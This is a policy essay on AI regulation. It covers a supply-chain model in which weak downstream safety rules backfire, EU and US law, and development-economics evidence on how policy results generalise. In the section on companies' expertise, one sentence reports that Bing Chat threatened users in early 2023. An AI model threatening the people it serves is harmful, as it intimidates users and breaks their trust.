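The final level will then be *m* even if the upstream developer does a little more, so that extra work would waste money. The developer compares its payoffs from the two options and takes the better one, but it can't go below its own legal minimum if it has one.

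### A minimum of 0.4 and a minimum of 0.6

Suppose r, c₁ and c₂ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Without a rule, the upstream developer chooses 0.25 and the downstream developer adds another 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the downstream developer to reach 0.4, which is below the product's current safety level. If the upstream developer invests nothing in safety, the downstream developer can still reach 0.4 and make a small profit of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4², or 0.04. The upstream developer then earns 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, with no costs. That is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it stops investing in safety, and final safety falls to 0.4.

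The downstream developer now does more safety work than before, 0.4 units instead of 0.25, even though the product is less safe.

| Minimum | Upstream safety | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Downstream 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Downstream 0.4, upstream 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
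| Downstream 1, upstream 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A downstream minimum of 0.6 makes the product safer, although the upstream developer does only enough to keep its customer in business. Keeping the downstream minimum at 0.4 and adding an upstream minimum of 0.25 restores final safety to 0.5. An upstream minimum of 0.1 would leave final safety at 0.4, because the upstream developer would earn 0.19 by doing the minimum, which is still more than 0.1875.

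With these numbers, a rule on the downstream developer alone reduces safety only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the upstream developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its work. A regulator could still set the minimum inside the range by accident, because nobody can observe how safe products would be without the rule, and that level can change.

Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and buyers start to pay 1.4 for each unit of safety instead of 1. Without the rule, final safety would be 0.7. With the rule, the upstream developer earns 0.42 by doing nothing and 0.3675 by investing as it would without the rule, so it does nothing and final safety stays at 0.6. The rule therefore lowers safety by 0.1, whereas it raised safety by 0.1 when buyers paid 1.

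### When backfiring occurs, and when both companies gain

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some minimum safety standard for the downstream company lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of minimums that lower safety is wider when the upstream developer's share is larger.

In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. If both companies would invest in both qualities without a rule, there is still some minimum safety standard for the downstream company that lowers safety. The companies would invest in both unless work on one quality makes the other much more expensive, or buyers care far more about one than the other. A minimum that lowers safety is always at or below the level of safety the companies would have reached without it. A minimum can also lower safety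 when it covers both companies, but not when it covers only the upstream developer.

The model also lets the companies bargain over the revenue split once they know the rule, which in some cases keeps safety from falling. With a minimum of 0.4, the companies would earn the most in total by giving the upstream developer just under 40 percent. At that share, the developer no longer gains from cutting its safety work, so final safety stays at 0.5. With a minimum of 0.49, the developer's share would have to be below 4 percent to prevent that cut. This would cost the companies more than they gained from it, so safety falls slightly. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue splits, and found some backfiring under each of three standard bargaining models.

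The last row of the table shows their more hopeful result. With minimums of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more. The companies could not have reached this outcome just by promising each other to do more. Once the upstream developer had invested 0.5, its customer could earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75, but only 0.25 by going on to 1. The upstream developer would expect this and invest less from the start. A law that binds both companies solves the problem, which may help explain why some firms ask for regulation.

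### How realistic the assumptions are

In the model, buyers pay more for a safer product. That is plausible when failures harm customers, as when a chatbot gives them wrong answers, but less plausible when failures harm other people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies using AI check its work too little when they bear only part of the losses from failures, and in the extreme case stop checking altogether.

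If buyers paid nothing for safety, the companies in the model would provide none without a rule, so no rule could reduce it. The finding that a weak standard can lower safety is therefore probably more relevant to everyday reliability than to catastrophic risk, where much of the harm would fall on people other than the buyers. However, developers do spend money on preventing catastrophes, partly because of their reputations and their employees' views, and they could cut that spending if they expected someone else to do the work.

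Real supply chains also have more than two companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a developer, a deployer that adapts the model, and a professional user, such as a bank, that has its own legal duties. None of them has complete information about the system. A developer could easily overestimate what the others will do.

Competition may change the result too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one upstream provider serving several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. In this model, minimum standards increase safety investment whether they apply upstream or downstream, and weak standards do not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in the earlier model and its lack of direct competition and bargaining between firms.

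The timing of the bargain may also explain part of the difference. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the revenue split before anyone invests, so the upstream developer keeps its share even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the provider has done its safety work, so a provider that did less of it would have a less valuable product to sell and presumably get a lower fee. Real contracts probably fall in between, since a customer can change suppliers but may find it expensive. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It also predicts that strict standards reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

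The result also depends on perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption. New York's hiring law shows that a company with a legal duty may do nothing about it. In the worked example with a minimum of 0.4, the upstream developer would cut its safety work only if it thought its customer was at least 80 percent likely to comply. Poor enforcement can therefore keep the rule from backfiring, as long as the upstream developer knows about it. If the developer wrongly felt certain of compliance and invested nothing, and the customer then ignored the rule, final safety would be only 0.25, half the level without a rule.

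The hardest assumption to defend seems to be that one number can measure safety, so that a unit of downstream work can replace a unit of upstream work. A company that makes medical software can test its summaries for errors, but it can't easily find a hidden weakness in the model it bought. It also can't prevent accidents inside the upstream developer's laboratory. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites happened during research and testing. No downstream standard, however strict, would have applied to them.

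### What Laufer and colleagues claim

The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, quotes Laufer as saying that a downstream rule lets the general provider "offload the safety burden onto the downstream specialist". The research finds that some weak rules backfire when they fall mainly on downstream companies, which is a narrower claim than the headline makes. In the model, a weak rule on upstream developers alone does not backfire.

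Laufer himself is more careful in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, writing that the model is "not a measure of any existing law". He adds that policymakers can't use it to choose between audits, liability, taxes and other options. He draws a comparison with a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but doesn't cover their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

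Laufer and colleagues mostly studied a single downstream company, and their conclusion leaves open how competition on either side would change the results. Their proofs also rely on squared costs. They show that harmful rules exist but not, in general, how much harm those rules would do, which matters a great deal for policy. In the worked example with an equal split, the worst rule reduces safety by about a quarter, but the units of safety are not tied to real accidents.

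### Who has duties under current laws

The EU AI Act imposes duties at both levels, because it regulates "high-risk" systems built for particular uses as well as general-purpose models. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that organisations using a high-risk system must follow its instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a downstream company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties, while for general-purpose models the EU's one-third test of computing power determines whether the company takes on a provider's duties.

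The Act was initially closer to the backfiring case. According to LawAI, it covered only AI systems with a specific purpose until lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Rules at both levels do not guarantee a good result, since in the worked example an upstream minimum of 0.1 was too low to help. Whether the EU's upstream duties are strict enough probably depends on how the Commission enforces them.

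The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply upstream, to the companies that train the largest models, and leave out most companies that only adapt them. In the theoretical model, such a rule can't lower safety. If the upstream minimum were 0.35, for example, the downstream developer would still add 0.25, and final safety would rise to 0.6. The main danger is that the rule may require too little to have any effect.

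But these state laws deal with catastrophic risk. Rules about discrimination in hiring, such as New York City's audit law and Illinois's civil rights law, mostly apply to the employers who use the software. A developer can therefore have strict duties concerning biological weapons but none concerning hiring bias. For everyday harms, parts of American law resemble the downstream-only case. A developer is in a similar position if its models fall below the frontier laws' computing threshold and its customers work in regulated industries.

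Upstream developers can also respond by doing more, as did the software vendors that published bias audits New York City's law didn't require of them. They probably wanted to reassure customers who needed an audit. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream developer can't demand this kind of help because the upstream developer has already made its choice. The city's law also sets no minimum level of fairness, so it doesn't match the model closely. Nobody has measured whether the vendors made their products fairer.

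The combination that most deserves watching is binding rules for organisations that adapt or use AI models, with only voluntary promises from developers. Marketplace's *Circular spaghetti* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an agreement with AI executives in the autumn of 2026 under which the industry will police itself. The researcher David Widder told the programme that the supply chain is full of mixed incentives and that he doubted the companies would police themselves. If developers' safety work remains voluntary while hospitals, banks and employers face growing legal duties, developers will have more reason to leave that work to them.

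Liability law is another way to involve both companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the principle from the economics of accidents that, when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party legally exempt from paying for it tends to take too little care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturers of defective software and components liable without proof of fault, so an injured person may be able to claim against more than one company in the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that whoever controls each part of a system should be responsible for it, regardless of how the companies have recorded ownership of the product. This would make it harder for an upstream developer to make its customer pay for faults the customer could not fix.

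### Do weak laws lead to stronger ones?

A weak law may also affect which laws come next. This effect is separate from backfiring because it depends on politicians' decisions rather than companies' investments. In political debate, "weak" usually describes a law with light duties, such as publishing a safety framework, whereas Laufer and colleagues use it for a minimum standard at or below what companies would do anyway.

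*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (Dickens, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and he sees lighter laws partly as preparation. A government that wants to restrict dangerous training will need to know who can do it, so early reporting rules could provide information and staff that a later law would need. Safety tests and whistleblower protections could also reveal alarming behaviour, which might persuade politicians to do more.

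A weak law may, however, lead politicians to decide they have dealt with the problem and ask why they need more rules. Campaigners also have limited time, and work on a weak bill can displace work on a strong one. Dickens thinks little work is displaced when no stronger bill is competing for votes and a group only has to issue a statement of support, as many did for the California and New York laws. He concludes that weak laws are good but strong ones are much better.

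In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the federal government accumulates "regulatory debt" when it applies laws written for other industries to AI, much as programmers accumulate technical debt when they patch old code instead of rewriting it. In software, each addition to a poor foundation costs more than the last. They want Congress to reorganise the existing rules and create a new expert agency.

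The evidence doesn't settle whether small steps help. Dickens's best source is a 1983 review of research on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some studies found the opposite. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about legislatures, where different people may vote on the second law and industry groups have time to organise against it.

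The evidence from state AI laws is mixed. Illinois adopted much of California's approach and added mandatory audits, and Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors a year after SB 53. But New York exempted some smaller developers from the heaviest duties when it amended its law. The 2026 incidents also increased pressure for regulation, so we can't tell how much of the later legislation SB 53 caused.

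A weak federal law could also preempt stricter state laws, however much politicians wanted them, as the FRONTIER Act's original text would have done.

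## How well results from one setting predict another

If people's reactions to small requests are weak evidence about legislatures, then studies of petrol stations and factories may be weak evidence about AI developers. Economists have studied, mostly in poorer countries, how far results carry over from one setting to another. One Kenyan trial kept the country, type of school and contracts the same and changed only the organisation in charge.

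### Kenya's contract teachers

Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. Such teachers cost much less than civil servants and can lose their jobs if they teach badly. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced a national programme to hire them. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested it in 192 government primary schools from June 2010 to October 2011 (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). They randomly assigned 64 schools to receive an extra teacher through the Ministry of Education, 64 to receive one through the charity World Vision, and 64 to receive none. The contracts and instructions were the same whether the ministry or the charity ran the programme.

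Test scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in schools without an extra teacher. In the ministry's schools the gain was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Whether the charity or the ministry ran the programme therefore seems to have been decisive, though the effect did not reverse.

The gap is less certain than it looks from these figures. Before adjusting for pupils' earlier scores, the gains were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.12. The ministry's schools happened to start with higher scores, so most of their later advantage existed from the start. Adjusting for this is normal practice, and Bold and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tampered with the draw. But even after the adjustment, the difference between the two programmes is only borderline statistically significant.

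The ministry and the charity were about equally good at finding teachers, and differences in the teachers' qualifications explain little. Two other explanations have more support, one of which is poor management. The ministry's teachers waited an average of three months for their pay, compared with two at the charity's schools, and pupils gained less where pay came later.

The other explanation is politics. Four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover teachers in the trial. Even so, 38 percent of the ministry's teachers believed the union represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of the charity's. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about a bad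 review. Bold and colleagues estimate that the dispute accounts for roughly half the gap, but the estimate rests on correlations and interviews with 111 teachers.

The trial also varied the contracts. Under the ministry, scores rose most (by 0.53 standard deviations) where teachers had higher pay, officials hired them centrally and the school's committee of parents and staff was trained to supervise them. Under the charity, the best version had the same pay and training, but schools hired the teachers themselves. Only four schools tried each of these versions, so the effect sizes are unreliable. If the pattern is real, the best way to hire teachers depends on who runs the programme, and a government that copies a single detail from a successful policy may not get the same benefit. The ministry's national programme left out both the training and the renewal of contracts based on performance.

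METR's voluntary reviews of Anthropic resemble the charity's programme, while the compulsory audits in Illinois will be closer to the ministry's. Even if Illinois copied METR's terms of access word for word, its auditors might be less frank than METR, since most of them will probably be commercial firms. A compulsory scheme also attracts organised opposition that a voluntary one can avoid.

### Two attendance schemes in one Indian district

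The charity Seva Mandir tried to reduce absence among teachers and later among nurses in Udaipur, a poor rural district of Rajasthan. Both schemes tied pay to machine-recorded attendance, and researchers randomly chose which schools and health centres took part. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) evaluates the teachers' scheme, which began in 2003. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluates the nurses' scheme, which the charity modelled on the first and which began in 2006.

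| | Teachers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The charity | The government |
| Proof of attendance | Photographs from a camera with a tamper-proof clock | Stamps from a locked time clock |
| Effect on pay | 50 rupees for each day beyond the tenth in a month | A deduction for missing more than half of the monitored days, and suspension for doing so again |
| Who could excuse an absence | The charity | Supervisors in the local health service |
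| Attendance at first | Rose immediately | 59 percent, compared with 30 percent at unmonitored centres |
| Attendance later | 79 percent over 30 months, compared with 58 percent at other schools | 43 percent in both groups |

(The nurses' figures are for centres with only one nurse, on the days when the charity monitored them.)

The teachers did not teach less once they were in the classroom, and after a year their pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher than at other schools. The nurses' scheme worked for about six months. Attendance then fell, but the official records showed more "exempt days", when a nurse was supposedly at a meeting or working in the villages, rather than more absences. They also showed more broken time clocks, some of which looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall.

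Exempt days counted as attendance, so a few exemptions were enough to cancel the penalty. Suppose a nurse comes to work on four of her 12 monitored days in a month. She has missed eight days, or two-thirds, and loses pay. If her supervisor exempts two of those eight, she is counted as missing only half and loses nothing.

The head of the district had proposed the penalties, so health officials could hardly refuse them. But the officials had to deal with angry nurses. Banerjee and colleagues think that officials found it easier to grant excuses than to ask for the scheme to be cancelled, which would have been embarrassing because the scheme required nurses to turn up only half the time. On paper everyone was following the rules, so the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anybody. Patients didn't complain, because most had given up on the public clinics, and patient numbers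 didn't rise when nurses' attendance did.

*Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network involved in both studies, concludes that officials quickly undermine such incentives if they have any discretion over applying them. That is a reasonable reading, but neither experiment randomly assigned the power to excuse absences. The two schemes also differed in profession, job security and how pay depended on attendance, so the comparison is weaker evidence than either experiment.

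The nurses' scheme shows that accurate measurement is not enough if the people who apply the rule have a reason to be lenient. AI rules leave similar room for leniency. For example, the EU's Code of Practice has an exception for developers that can't find a qualified outside evaluator. In Udaipur, the supervisors refused to share their lists of exempt days with the researchers. An AI regulator could make exemptions harder to abuse by publishing each one with the reason for it.

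### How much results vary between studies

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compares studies of the same kind of programme in different places, using 635 papers on 20 kinds of programme, such as bed nets, school meals and microfinance. According to *Generalisability*, an online guide to trial design, Vivalt found that predicting from one study whether a similar study will find a positive or a negative effect gives the right answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A prediction of the effect's size is likely to be wrong by about 249 percent.

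Her method treats each study's result as a sum:

measured result = average effect + local difference + sampling error

Sampling error comes from chance differences in who a study happened to include, and larger studies reduce it. More data from the first setting cannot remove real differences between settings. In a 2019 presentation of this work, Vivalt attributed only 9 percent of the variation to sampling error.

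Suppose a programme raises test scores by 0.1 standard deviations on average, and its true effect follows a bell curve across places. If the standard deviation of that curve is 0.05, the programme raises scores in about 98 percent of places. If it is 0.2, the programme raises scores in only 69 percent and lowers them in the rest, even though the average effect is the same.

A wrong prediction about direction does not usually mean that the effect reversed in the strict sense, because many of the effects are close to zero and a small difference can change their sign. Some results carry over much better than others. In the 2019 figures, which were slightly more favourable overall, Vivalt could predict the direction of the effect of bed nets on malaria and of conditional cash payments on school enrolment at least 90 percent of the time. For microfinance and financial education, she could do little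 better than chance. Bed nets and cash payments act directly on the outcome, whereas a small loan helps only if the borrower finds a good use for it.

If directness is the reason, some of the economic findings should carry over to AI better than others. Checkers who depend on their clients for business were lenient in Gujarat, New York and Chile, and that incentive is simple enough to apply to AI auditors too. The effect of price disclosure depended on how both buyers and sellers used the information, and its direction varied between countries. Predicting the effect of publishing AI safety frameworks from any one of those countries would be much riskier.

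Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she accounted for the size of the studies. Kenya's result fits this wider pattern. Accounting for each study's characteristics made the results noticeably easier to predict, so some of the variation that looks random comes from differences that researchers can identify.

The gap between research and government practice also appears in rich countries. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examines "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter that encourage people to do something without forcing them. It compares all 126 trials run by two of the largest American government nudge units, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. Nudges in the journal trials increased the share of people who took the desired action by an average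 of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials.

The government's nudges worked, but their effect was only about a sixth of the published one. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose a nudge really adds 2 percentage points, and a small trial can detect only effects above 6 points. If journals publish only the trials that detect an effect, every published estimate will be at least three times the true effect. Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudge that governments used. The 2020 working paper suggests that governments relied more on letters and less on personal contact, probably because of institutional constraints.

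DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the results of government nudge trials. Most guessed too high, but those who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right. Experience running a policy may therefore be a better guide to its effects than the published literature. Few people have this experience with AI laws, because most of the laws are too new.

### Published reversals as a selected sample

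The same selection probably affects the evidence on policies that backfire. A driving ban that increases pollution makes a more interesting paper than one that has no effect. Other authors then repeat the surprising result more often than they test it, as they did with Mexico City's second cars. Anyone who collects cases where a design detail mattered adds another round of selection.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 policies, of which 40 do harm and 960 have no effect. If their studies detect real harm half the time and mistakenly find harm in 2.5 percent of the harmless policies, the researchers will correctly find harm in 20 policies and mistakenly find it in 24. If journals publish those 44 findings and little else, readers will think that policies often backfire, and more than half of the findings they read will be wrong.

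This objection applies strongly to any claim about how often details reverse a policy's effect, because nobody has drawn a random sample of audit or disclosure laws and counted the reversals. Reversals may be rare, and most poorly designed rules may simply achieve less.

The objection is weaker against the best individual cases. Chance alone will rarely produce both a clear benefit from one version of a policy and a clear harm from another. For price disclosure, separate teams found effects in both directions, and some also tested predictions of their explanation, such as a larger fall for petrol than for diesel in Germany. These cases show that a reversal can happen and how, which is enough reason to check a draft law for the same weakness but not to assume it will be there.

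Some policy failures may also go unstudied, because researchers need permission and data, and officials who expect an embarrassing result have reason to refuse. For example, Denmark's competition authority withheld its older data on concrete prices.

### What is different about AI developers

**There are only a handful of AI developers.** If each company has a 90 percent chance of responding as lawmakers hope, about 450 of 500 factories will do so, and average pollution will almost certainly fall. With five AI developers, the chance that all of them do so is only 59 percent. Details that govern how the worst company behaves, such as whether it can choose its own auditor, therefore matter more for AI than they did in Gujarat. But a regulator can get to know five companies and discuss problems with each. If it also has the power to act on what it learns, the exact wording of a general rule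 matters less than it does for thousands of petrol stations.

**The technology changes quickly.** The Kenyan trial ended in 2011, but its results didn't appear in a journal until 2018. The nurses' scheme looked like a success for six months, and Perth's petrol companies took about nine years to learn to coordinate using public prices. An equally slow study of an AI rule would describe models that nobody used any more. The power to revise a threshold therefore matters more than it would in a stable industry, and the initial level matters less.

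**The worst outcomes are rare.** Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a law halves it. The chance of avoiding one for ten years rises from about 90 percent to 95 percent, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether the law worked. Rules about what companies must report before anyone gets hurt therefore matter more, because those reports may be the only evidence available. The size of a fine after a catastrophe matters less, since the catastrophe could ruin the company anyway. Gujarat's accuracy pay would also be hard to copy in full. A regulator could reward an auditor whose results are confirmed when someone repeats the tests, but it could not easily reward a correct estimate of catastrophic risk.

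**The companies have most of the expertise.** Gujarat's regulator knew enough about the state's factories to choose well which ones to inspect. An AI regulator that knows much less than the companies will make worse use of the same freedom to choose. Rules about what companies must write down, and who may read it, matter more for AI than for petrol, because anyone can read petrol prices on a sign. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. The paper also quotes legal advice warning companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

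**Countries compete over AI.** A company can train a model abroad, whereas a petrol station can't move there. A dangerous model could also do as much damage from abroad as from home, while Santiago's old cars did less damage once they had left the city. So it matters more than usual whether a law covers models trained in a country or models sold there, because a company can avoid a law on sales only by giving up that country's customers. The choice matters less for light duties, such as publishing a framework, because few companies would leave a large market to avoid them.

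International rivalry can also affect how officials apply a law. Members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it might hurt American competitiveness. Officials with the same worry may be tempted to grant exemptions, just as the nurses' supervisors granted them under pressure from their staff. Who has the power to exempt a company from a rule therefore matters more when countries are competing.

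### How much evidence to wait for

Because of these differences, policymakers lack good evidence from AI and have only uncertain evidence from elsewhere. Some argue that they should therefore hold back. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contend that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 others argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

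*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to disclose, gradual social harms are hard to measure, and much of the research comes from people with ties to the industry. The paper points out that the 2024 article did not list the company affiliations of five of its authors. Unprecedented accidents also leave no evidence in advance. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

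The paper's main argument depends on distinguishing *substantive* from *process* regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. The paper accepts that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argues that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

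It lists 15 process rules. In February 2025 it found that only one of them, a government institute for AI safety, was fully in place in the United States. The state laws have since added several others, including incident reports and, in Illinois, independent audits.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since the California report by Bommasani and colleagues also recommends policies that generate evidence. They still disagree mostly about substantive rules, such as a government's power to block a model's release. The case for waiting is strongest there, because a mistaken ban could do a great deal of harm. But waiting could also do harm, and the people asking for more evidence are not always the ones who would suffer it.

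*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is too confident about process rules, however. It calls the risk of unnecessary paperwork for companies "practically negligible" compared with the risks from AI. That may be true of its example, confidential registration. But mandatory price disclosure is also a process rule, and in Denmark and Chile it seems to have helped sellers at buyers' expense. The paper expects companies to take more care when outsiders can read their records, but New York's employers instead paid for bias audits and kept the poor results to themselves. Process rules should be checked for harmful responses like any other rules, though they are usually easier to repeal.

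Policymakers would also find it hard to meet a high standard of evidence by waiting. Even a randomised trial in Kenyan schools did not reliably predict what the Kenyan government would achieve with the same contracts. For a new AI law, the most useful evidence will probably come from how the law works in practice, if someone plans from the start to collect it.

There are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial, but other parts of AI policy have enough cases. New York City could randomly choose which employers without a published bias audit to inspect first, then see whether the inspected ones were more likely to publish an audit the next year. A state could have a second laboratory repeat a random sample of an AI auditor's tests. Officials would also have to wait for the results. Kenya's government, under political pressure, hired its 18,000 teachers without waiting.
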